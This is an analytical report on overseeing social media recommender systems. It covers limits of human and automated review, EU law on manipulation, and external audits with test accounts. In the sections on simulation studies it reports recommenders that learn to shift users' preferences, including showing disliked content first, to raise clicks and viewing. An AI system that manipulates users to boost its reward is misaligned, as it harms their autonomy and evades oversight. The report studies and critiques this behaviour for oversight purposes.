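Speed is another obstacle. At 10 seconds a post, a reviewer would need five minutes to approve a feed of 30 posts that Twitter's system built in under 1.5 seconds. If people approved feeds hours in advance, the feeds would ignore whatever users had done since. Reviewing selections afterwards may help to improve the system, but it comes too late for the person who saw the posts.

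Finally, a reviewer would need to know why the system chose a post, but the system would provide only a score. Twitter's 2023 ranking model had about 48 million parameters, used thousands of pieces of information and produced ten probabilities, each for a different kind of engagement. A reviewer could not tell from a 6% chance of a like whether the model had detected an interest in nutrition or an eating disorder. The model can predict engagement without distinguishing the two, because the person is likely to watch in both cases.

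### Automated reviewers

Software could avoid several of these problems. It could check a selection in milliseconds, take account of the whole session and use private records without any employee reading them. It would also be consistent. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of moderation under the DSA, found that automated moderation tends to be faster than manual moderation and to vary less from country to country. But even a small error rate produces a great many errors when the software checks 17.6 billion selections a day.

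If one selection in 100,000 were harmful, TikTok would make 176,000 harmful selections a day in the EU. The table shows how an automated reviewer would perform at two settings. All the rates are invented, but they are generous to the software, because a viewing history reveals little about a viewer's state of mind.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful selections flagged | 95% | 60% |
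| Share of harmless selections flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful selections caught per day | 167,200 | 105,600 |
| Harmful selections missed per day | 8,800 | 70,400 |
| False alarms per day | 176 million | 1.76 million |
| Alarms that are correct | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 18 |
| People needed to check the alarms | 61,000 | 650 |

The sensitive setting classifies 99% of selections correctly, but nearly all its alarms are false because harmless selections far outnumber harmful ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the software would have to catch 95% of harmful selections while flagging only about one in 105,000 harmless ones. TikTok has enough moderators to staff the strict setting, but that setting would miss 40% of harmful selections, and the 650 people checking its alarms would be missing the same information that any other reviewer is missing.

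TikTok could do without those people and replace every flagged video with another. At the sensitive setting, a user who sees 186 videos a day would lose about two harmless ones, which most people would never notice. But the losses would probably be uneven. Videos about recovering from an eating disorder resemble videos that encourage one, so the people who make and need them might lose far more than two a day. The misses could be uneven too. If the software fails to recognise a teenager's pattern of viewing one day, it will probably fail again the next, so the 8,800 misses a day could repeatedly affect the same few hundred people.

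Platforms publish accuracy figures that look much better than these invented ones. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, TikTok reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 97.6% (the share of flagged items that broke the rules), a recall of 93.8% (the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught) and an overall accuracy of 91.8%. If all three figures come from the same set of items, about 96% of that set must have broken the rules. Out of 1,000 items, 964 would be violations, of which the software would catch 904 and miss 60. It would also flag 22 harmless items, making 82 errors in all, which matches the 91.8% accuracy. Few ordinary feeds can contain 96% violations, so an overseer could learn very little from these figures about how the software performs on one.

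TikTok had reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the previous half-year. A change in method would explain the drop to 91.8% more easily than a sudden decline in the software would.

Overall accuracy can mislead even when a company calculates it correctly. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, although its software caught only 52% of violations. YouTube reported that its software was 98.9% accurate on user content and caught 0.15% of violations. If those two figures describe the same items, a program that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. An overseer should therefore ask how common violations were in the test, how many of them the software missed, and how anyone found the ones it missed.

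All these figures concern items, and two moderators can at least look at the same video and argue about whether it breaks a rule. An automated reviewer of selections would have to be trained on examples of selections that harmed someone, and no platform has published such a collection. A company with a model that could recognise harmful selections would be unlikely to use it as a separate reviewer, because it could add the model's prediction to the ranking formula with a large negative weight, as X does with the chance that a user will report a post. The overseer would then have to test that prediction too.

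### Content made for one viewer

If 100,000 people see a video, reviewing it once covers 100,000 selections. But if software generates a separate video for each viewer, each video is shown only once, so there are as many items to review as selections. The reviewer counts in the first table would then apply to item review too.

One check can still cover every viewer of most AI-generated videos, because a creator publishes each video for anyone to see. AI tools do add to the number of videos. TikTok (2025) counted more than 8.7 million videos that creators had labelled as AI-generated and about 5.5 million that it had labelled automatically. YouTube reported that more than a million channels a day used its AI creation tools in December 2025. One check could also cover every viewer of a clip on Meta's Vibes or OpenAI's Sora, two feeds of AI-generated clips that opened in September 2025, because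 other users had made the clips and the apps could show each one to many people.

Advertising is closer to the difficult case. Since 2023, Meta has offered advertisers tools that generate variations of an advertisement's text and images. Suppose an advertiser approves ten pictures, ten headlines and ten captions, and software chooses a combination for each viewer. A moderator can check the 30 parts, but they can be combined into 1,000 different advertisements. A harmless picture of a thin woman and a harmless headline about summer might together convey a harmful message to an anxious teenager that neither would convey alone. If the software also writes a new headline for each viewer, there is no fixed list to check. The overseer would have to examine the instructions and limits that the company gives the generator and test what it produces for different kinds of people, much as they would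 with a recommender. The company would also have to keep a copy of each advertisement, because nobody else can look it up once it has disappeared from the viewer's screen.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines human oversight without requiring people to review every output. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The Article comes closest to case-by-case review for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before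 anyone acts on it, which is practical when matches are rare and each one may lead to an arrest.

Only some of these powers would be useful for overseeing a feed. Staff could monitor how often teenagers receive long runs of diet videos, or switch off the ranking model and fall back on a simpler feed. Reversing a single selection would achieve little, because the next candidate would take its place. Interpreting the output would be the hardest requirement to meet, because it is a set of probabilities.

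Article 14 does not cover ordinary social media feeds in any case. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The proposal was dropped in negotiations with the member states, so the final list, Annex III, omits these systems. A recommender could still count as high-risk under another entry, for example if a company intended it to target job advertisements or to influence how people vote. An overseer of ordinary feeds in the EU therefore has to rely mainly on the DSA.

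## Deciding what would count as manipulation, and how to measure it

After a sixteen-year-old, here called Ines, lingers on eleven diet videos, her feed shows her a twelfth. To call that choice manipulative, an overseer needs a definition that covers some choices and excludes others, because a definition that covered every choice wouldn't help the overseer decide which feeds to change.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes three existing proposals. The first defines it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as a subliminal message would. The second defines it as pressure that falls short of force, as in blackmail, and the third as trickery, as when Iago stokes Othello's jealousy. The paper's own definition is closest to trickery. It says that manipulating someone means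 intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about what had moved them.

Manipulation is covert, whereas people usually know when they are being persuaded (given reasons to weigh) or coerced (left with only one sensible option). Deception is one kind of manipulation, and some nudges count too. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, but a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level relies on customers not noticing. Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria "plausibly manipulative" and add that its benefits might still justify it.

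Ines's feed fits parts of this definition. Her worries about her body are a weakness that a platform may be able to infer. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied ever using this to target advertisements. But Ines probably knows that the app responds to what she watches, even if she doesn't know that it counted the seconds. It is also hard to say who intended to influence her, since nobody at the company chose the video.

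*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, disputes the link that Susser and colleagues draw between manipulation and loss of autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test the claim empirically. For an overseer, this means that proving a hidden influence on Ines would not also prove that she had lost control of her choices.

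### Four tests for one viewer

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider systems that might manipulate people even if their designers didn't intend it. They find that definitions of manipulation draw on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An overseer can ask about each separately.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve the system's score during training. A feed trained on viewing time has an incentive to show Ines videos she will watch. Manipulation would involve an incentive to change Ines herself. One way to look for such an incentive is to draw a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from the system's choices to whatever earns it a reward. If a path runs from the choice of video to how Ines feels about her body, then to how long she watches tomorrow, and then to the reward, the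 system could gain by changing how she feels. If the reward covers only the current video, that path is missing. An incentive is not proof of manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it.

Intent in this sense doesn't require a mind. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system that can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They also report Ashton's stricter definition, modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The recommender had hundreds of other candidates for Ines. It can observe that she keeps watching, it predicted that she would, and it gains when she does. It neither measures nor predicts her distress. By Ashton's conditions, the system might intend her to keep watching, but it hardly intends her to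 be unhappy.

Covertness is hard to use as a test for manipulation. Ines may not know that software chose the video, how engineers trained that software, or which of her actions it used, and Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which kind of ignorance should matter. If not understanding the ranking model is enough, every feed is covert for almost every user, and the test cannot distinguish one feed from another. Asking users is unreliable, partly because people tend to agree when an interviewer suggests that something influenced them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same ideas to the draft law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

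By one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. To apply this to Ines, an overseer has to decide what she would have watched instead. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out harm could also cover software that orders maths exercises to help a pupil learn. That software also has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it has to do so to be useful.

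On the facts so far, Ines's case does not clearly meet any of the four tests. Whether there was an incentive depends on how the company trained the system, and whether there was harm depends on a comparison that nobody has made. An overseer who reports the result of each test separately will at least show where evidence is missing.

### The reply that a feed gives people what they want

A platform can answer that Ines watched all eleven videos and could have swiped past any of them. Economists call the preferences people show through their choices revealed preferences, and the ones they say they have stated preferences. On this view, the feed only reflects what Ines wants and does not steer her.

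Some evidence supports the reply. Milli, Carroll and colleagues note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that many people suspected YouTube's recommendations of gradually leading viewers to extreme political videos. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, so they were apparently looking for those videos. Even a feed that selects angrier posts than a chronological one might be choosing what its user would have picked if the app had offered finer control than following or unfollowing an account.

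Ines may linger on a video because it worries her, which weakens the reply. A platform could ask her what she wants instead of going by how long she watches. Carroll and colleagues suggest questions about what people want to want, such as how much time they would like to spend on the app next month. Even then, the company would profit if she stayed longer than she would like, and a teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for more diet videos.

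The reply also assumes that Ines had her preferences before she opened the app. If the feed helped create her interest in dieting, satisfying that interest is a much weaker defence.

### How a system could gain by changing its users

A myopic system maximises the next reaction, so it chooses whichever video Ines is most likely to watch now. A long-horizon system maximises the total over many selections, so it may accept a poor result now to get better ones later. Engineers usually build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward.

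In this invented example, the system chooses two videos in a row. Ines has a 40% chance of finishing a weight-loss video and a 20% chance of finishing a swimwear video. But the swimwear video makes her self-conscious and raises her chance of finishing a weight-loss video afterwards to 65%.

| | First video | Second video (weight loss) | Expected number watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
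| Swimwear first | 0.20 | 0.65 | **0.85** |

The myopic system starts with the weight-loss video, because 0.40 is more than 0.20. The long-horizon system starts with the swimwear video, which Ines likes less. It can do this without a concept of self-consciousness, given enough records in which viewers who saw swimwear first went on to watch more.

A much smaller effect can still increase total expected views if it lasts. Showing the less-liked video initially lowers expected views by 0.20. If it raises the chance of watching each later video by *g*, total expected views increase once there are more than 0.20 ÷ *g* later videos. With a rise of two percentage points, that takes eleven videos, or less than six minutes at thirty seconds each.

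X's published formula is myopic in this sense, since it has no term for what the user does on later days. But if staff tried several sets of weights for two months and kept whichever one retained users longest, they would be selecting for long-term effects on users, even though no single prediction accounted for them. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility about retraining and tuning in general. Companies considered long-horizon systems partly as a cure for clickbait, because a system optimised over a longer period is rewarded less for disappointing people with misleading thumbnails. Carroll and colleagues point out the irony that such a system also has more opportunity to change people.

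### What researchers have simulated

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by getting better at prediction or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They wanted to know when a system meant to be myopic would start changing its users.

They first used a simple game in which the software could give up half a point each round to gain a full point in the next. Software that optimises only for the current round should never make that trade, and ordinary training produced software that almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from its current round, but copies that had made the trade earlier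 scored well and survived, so large groups often ended up making it. Even without an outer loop, software trained with Q-learning, a common method, learned to make the trade in three runs out of five.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more or less depending on how well it suited them. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner. They also changed readers' interests faster and further, although this extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%. Rotating the software between groups of users, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the recommender. Because the team built the drift in readers' interests into the simulation, the result is evidence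 about training methods and provides little evidence about how real readers change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated something close to the two-video example, with a system that recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others, but each right-wing article shown made the user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the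 centrist user, whom no article could polarise.

They call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Someone with a simulator could test for this by training the system in both worlds and comparing the results, but no outsider could run that test on a live feed.

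Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as many clicks as the tampering system. A company might therefore lose very little by ruling out tampering, but the training settled on tampering in every repeat of the experiment.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. The users started with similar tastes and became more predictable if their tastes moved towards certain other directions. A long-horizon system moved most users' tastes to a single region of the circle. A myopic system moved them the same way, though less far, so making a system myopic doesn't guarantee that it will avoid preference shift, a change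 in what users want caused by the system's selections. The team also trained a model on past choices to forecast how a new recommender would change people's tastes, which a company could do before launch. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' tastes, and that real settings may differ.

There is much less evidence about deployed feeds. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The 2023 paper on the four tests adds some circumstantial evidence. Angry posts and clickbait spread as they would if recommenders had learned to exploit them, and companies have had to demote both by hand. People also write what gets attention, which could explain part of this pattern. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to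 use reinforcement learning, but none of these papers shows a live feed steering people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Nobody can find out whether this happens unless a company opens its system, which would put its reputation at risk.

### Turning the charge into measurements

An overseer who cannot prove manipulation can still measure parts of it. Each of the following measures answers a narrower question.

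The distance between what a feed shows and what its user says she wants is relevant to the reply about revealed preferences. Suppose Ines rates a pool of posts, and the overseer compares her ten favourites with the ten that the feed ranked highest. If six posts are on both lists, the distance is 0.4, because four of the feed's ten are not among her favourites. The overseer can also compare her average ratings for the two lists to see whether she dislikes those four posts or they only narrowly missed her top ten.

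A feed's concentration on one topic is easy to calculate. One common index squares each topic's share of the feed and adds the results. If 12 of Ines's 20 videos are about weight loss, four about music and four about football, the index is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. If someone else divides the weight-loss videos equally into dieting, exercise and body image, the same feed scores 0.20. The overseer should therefore choose the topics before looking at the feed. The index also ignores order, so twelve weight-loss videos in a row score the same as twelve spread through an evening. Nor does it distinguish harmful concentration from harmless, so a contented football fan may score higher than Ines.

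Amplification compares a feed with a baseline:

**amplification = share of the personalised feed ÷ share of the baseline feed**

A result above 1 means the personalised feed shows more of something than the baseline does. It doesn't measure whether the user wanted more of it.

Preference shift comes closest to the charge that a feed changes people:

**preference shift = change in what users want under the personalised feed − change under the baseline feed**

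The subtraction matters because people's tastes change anyway, especially at sixteen. Two comparable groups have to use the feeds, one group on each. The overseer also needs some evidence of what people want other than their clicks, since they can only click on what a feed offers. A researcher running a simulation can read each user's preferences directly, but an overseer has to infer those of real people.

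These measures can show what happened to the feed or to its users, but they cannot detect intent. To learn whether the system was selecting for those effects, an overseer would need the company's training objectives and internal tests.

### How the choice of baseline can reverse a finding

Suppose 30% of Ines's feed is about weight loss. The table compares it with three other feeds, using invented figures.

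| Baseline feed | Weight loss in the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 40% | 0.75 |
| Most popular videos in her country | 10% | 3 |
| Videos picked at random | 1% | 30 |

The company and a campaigner could both truthfully describe the ranking's effect on Ines's exposure to weight loss content, the company saying that it cuts her exposure by a quarter and the campaigner that it multiplies her exposure by 30. The chronological feed contains more of this content than the personalised one because Ines follows many fitness accounts. But she may follow them because the personalised feed showed them to her. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their own chronological baseline may already include part of the feed's effect, because earlier recommendations influence whom people follow.

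The sign of a preference shift can also depend on the comparison used. Suppose Ines's interest in dieting, on a scale of 0 to 100, rises from 40 to 55 over a year on a personalised feed. Compared with her starting point, the shift is +15. If the interest of similar teenagers on a chronological feed rises from 40 to 50, the shift compared with theirs is +5. If the interest of those on a feed of popular videos reaches 60, the shift compared with theirs is −5, and the personalised feed seems to have protected her.

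Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation produced a reversal without using invented percentages. They scored the same recommenders on how well their selections matched three versions of each user's preferences. The third column shows a long-horizon system that they penalised during training for changing users' tastes.

| Preferences used to judge the selections | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
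|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | **7.49** | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | **6.21** |
| Those users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | **4.57** |

A company that looks at current engagement alone sees only the first row, where the unpenalised long-horizon system is the best of the three. That system is the worst in the other two rows because the preferences it satisfied were ones it had produced.

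Neither of the standards in the lower rows is neutral. Judging people by their initial tastes treats all learning as damage. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate how tastes would develop naturally, but nobody reads a random feed, and natural development may not be good. In their later paper on the four tests, they ask what follows if people would have become more polarised without the system. They also ask what having no recommender would mean, since the alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no app at all.

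An overseer should choose the baseline to fit the question. A chronological feed is a good baseline for measuring what ranking adds to the accounts a person already follows, and the version without profiling that the DSA requires is a good one for measuring what personal data adds. To find out whether Ines would be better off without the app, the overseer would have to compare her with people who don't use it. Naming the baseline before seeing the results also removes the temptation to pick the one with the most striking ratio.

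### Twitter's ranking compared with what users wanted

Milli and colleagues made two comparisons using the same people. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen so they couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about the roughly 20 tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The questions covered the author's and reader's emotions, the tweet's politics, and whether the reader wanted to see more like it.

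The team had registered its main hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers usually varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
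| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Both sides of the argument can use these figures. Twitter's ranking was slightly better than the chronological feed at choosing tweets that people said they wanted, and readers felt a little happier as well as angrier. But it did worse on political tweets, and it increased anger most in those tweets. Twitter's own trials had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so at least for politics, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

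For the second comparison, the researchers built a feed from stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. People seem to have rejected attacks on their own side but kept attacks on the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side. Stated preferences are therefore a useful standard for judging a feed, but a feed built on them alone could have its own faults.

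The study has limits that matter for a charge of manipulation. Each survey took one snapshot, so the study measured how people felt immediately after reading. Measuring lasting changes in their views would require experiments over weeks or months. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The stated-preference feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked. The results establish amplification against a chronological baseline and a gap between engagement and stated preference in political tweets, but they do not show that either was a goal of Twitter's system.

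### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply even to systems that are not on its high-risk list, such as social media recommenders. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

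The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission adopted guidelines on it, which are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Article means, and that the Commission wants each case assessed individually. The guidelines break each ban into conditions, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* emphasises that a practice is prohibited only if it meets all of them. The guidelines discuss personalised advertisements under this ban, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that they also connect it with manipulative practices that could do significant harm in the media sector. Personalising a feed is therefore not enough to break the ban, but a recommender is not exempt just because it only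 orders other people's videos.

The word "purposefully" would make it hard to apply the provision to Ines's feed. The provision covers effects as well as aims, so a company need not have wanted to distort her behaviour, but the technique itself must still be purposefully manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the final text, proposed interpreting the word using the concept of intent described above, which would cover systematic patterns in a system's behaviour but not accidents. The condition about decisions raises the baseline problem again, because someone has to establish what Ines would otherwise have done.

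A twelfth diet video, selected because Ines had watched eleven, would probably not meet these conditions on its own. The case would be much stronger if the system had learned to show her swimwear first because this increased her later viewing, and if the company had seen this in its tests and left it running. Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. That ban may suit a sixteen-year-old's case better because it doesn't require a manipulative technique, though it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The DSA's risk duties don't require intent or covertness, so the Commission can order a platform to deal with the risk to users like Ines without first proving that anyone manipulated her.

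## Testing from outside with test accounts and donated data

Nobody can decide whether Ines's feed breaks a rule without first finding out what TikTok serves to users like her. Outsiders can open test accounts, also called sock puppets, and record what the platform serves to them. Real users can also give researchers records of what they saw, which is called data donation. Either method can measure what a feed contains without the company's help, but measuring what the feed does to people takes an experiment.

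### The steps of an audit

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps of an audit, from posing a question to analysing what the platform served. An auditor might ask, for example, whether Ines gets diet videos partly because of her age.

1. Write a question that contains a comparison. "Does TikTok promote dieting?" is too vague to test. A better question is whether TikTok shows a larger share of diet videos to an account registered as sixteen than to one registered as twenty-one that behaves in the same way.
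2. Define the user profiles. The accounts should share a gender, country, device and set of interests, and differ only in date of birth. Solarova and colleagues used ages 16–17 and 20–21, which are close enough together that generational tastes should matter little.
3. Script the behaviour, including what each account searches for, how long it watches, what it likes and when it is online. Paired accounts should run at the same time, because the supply of videos changes from hour to hour.
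4. Collect every item, including those the account skips, with its position and the time. Screenshots help, because some advertising labels appear on the screen but not in the text data behind it.
5. Label the items by a definition written beforehand, and have people check a sample by hand.
6. Compare the profiles with each other, and compare accounts that have the same profile. If two sixteen-year-old accounts differ from each other as much as they differ from the adult accounts, the auditor has no evidence that age matters.

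Researchers run identical accounts side by side as the nearest substitute for repeating a test under the same conditions. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) explains that a recommender responds to past activity by the user and by other people, so a second run starts from different conditions.

### Scripted accounts, AI-driven accounts or donated data

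A scripted account follows a fixed rule, such as watching every video tagged #diet to the end and skipping the rest. This is useful for testing one signal, such as whether watch time alone can change a feed. But the rule may be so simple that hardly anyone behaves that way. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran a TikTok account that watched videos with tags such as #sad and #depression twice and everything else once. After 224 videos, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about depression. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, finds the result chilling but doubts that many human users are interested only in depression.

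With an AI-driven account, a language model predicts how a particular kind of person would react to each post. This helps when the auditor wants to simulate, say, a religious conservative, because nobody could write rules to cover that person's reactions to thousands of unpredictable posts. The predictions may be stereotyped, though, and running the model on every post adds to the cost.

Donated data records what real people did and saw, often over months, so it is the best of the three for finding out how common something is. It is less useful for identifying causes. If Ines's history is full of diet videos, the history alone doesn't show how much of this is due to TikTok's recommendations and how much to her own choices. Volunteers may also differ from typical users. One researcher told AlgorithmWatch that only keen supporters of auditing will install a browser plug-in, and he preferred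 to use the copies of personal data that EU law lets users download.

Auditors can correct part of such an imbalance. Of the 806 Twitter users whose feeds Milli and colleagues collected in 2023, 76.7% leaned left. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reused the data and paired each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a left-leaning one of similar age, gender, race, education and income. This balanced the two sides but discarded 430 people, and it could not correct for differences between the remaining 376 and people who would never join such a study.

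| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Does watch time alone change the feed? | Scripted accounts |
| Does X treat a conservative differently if his profile gives an older age? | AI-driven accounts |
| How many teenagers get long runs of diet videos? | Donated data |
| Do real users see what the test accounts saw? | Test accounts and donated data together |

### Fourteen personas on X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran AI-driven accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, home, race and education drawn from population statistics, and a political type defined by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each post with the persona's description and chose whether to like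 the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

The plan was for 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in all, split across four conditions. One persona, for example, was a religious conservative man in Nevada aged between 30 and 49. Twenty of his accounts would give X matching details, 20 would connect from Texas, 20 would register a birth date that made him over 65, and 20 would use a woman's name. GPT-4o would act as the same man in all 80. Only 826 accounts passed X's verification, an average of about 15 per group instead of 20. They recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts, with sessions split equally between For You and the chronological Following feed.

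This design can separate a user's profile from a user's behaviour. An audit that compares a young progressive with an old conservative cannot tell whether X responded to their ages or to what they liked. Morosini and colleagues instead estimated this quantity for each persona:

**effect of a profile detail = average outcome with the changed detail − average outcome with the original detail**

The outcome is the share of some type of post in For You minus its share in Following. Suppose toxic posts make up 6% of For You and 4% of Following for the man's ordinary accounts, and 7% and 4% for those registered as over 65. The outcomes are 2 and 3 percentage points, so the effect of the older age is 1 point. The accounts follow the same instructions but may act differently, because if X serves different posts to the older accounts, GPT-4o reacts to different posts and the accounts' histories diverge.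 The estimate rightly includes this divergence, because the changed birth date caused it.

#### What For You amplified

The table shows how much more or less of each type the accounts saw in For You than in Following. A figure of +39.2% equals an amplification of 1.392, as defined earlier. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so the true difference could be in either direction.

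| Type of post | Share of Following | All personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Almost all of the increase in toxic posts was in the feeds of left-leaning personas, so the average describes neither group well. Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but this amounted to about 1.5 extra posts per hundred, while the 14.2% increase in political posts amounted to 5.4 extra posts per hundred. Because For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the figures measure the effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

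The increase in right-leaning posts does not establish that X's system favoured posts because they were right-leaning. Efstratiou and colleagues found a similar advantage for right-leaning accounts in the Twitter data from February 2023. The advantage disappeared once they adjusted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted them. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 matched participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. An overseer might still object to an advantage that depends on the owner's attention, and adjusting for that attention could hide part of the problem if he mostly replies to one side.

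The measured gap also depended on how long the test ran. Left-leaning posts were 21.7% less common in For You on the accounts' first day, but only 6.2% less common over their first week.

#### Effects that cancelled out

Changing age, gender or location made little difference on average across all the personas. Morosini and colleagues tested these three profile details against six types of post, the sixth being posts by authors with many followers. Only two of the 18 effects passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An older age raised the outcome for toxic posts by 0.8 points, and a more urban location lowered the outcome for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the 18 tests.

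These details can affect what X shows each persona even when their average effect is zero. For example, an older age could add 3 points of left-leaning posts for one persona and remove 3 for another. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated the effects separately for each persona. Of the 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For left-leaning posts, none of the three averages was significant, but seven of the 42 separate estimates were. For each of the six types of post, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the persona effects were zero.

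The averaged analysis also coded every move to an older age group as +1 and every move to a younger one as −1, so it could miss an effect if X treated middle-aged users differently from both the young and the old.

Morosini and colleagues rightly call the persona results exploratory, since each group had about 15 accounts. Perhaps half of the 26 effects are due to chance, and nobody knows which ones. An overseer could use the effects to choose a few personas for a larger test, but no single effect is enough evidence to accuse X of discrimination.

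The data are also more than a year older than the ranking model that X published in January 2026. They describe newly created accounts on the previous system in an unusually political month. The method would work on the current feed, but the results may be different.

### How much of a TikTok feed follows from past behaviour

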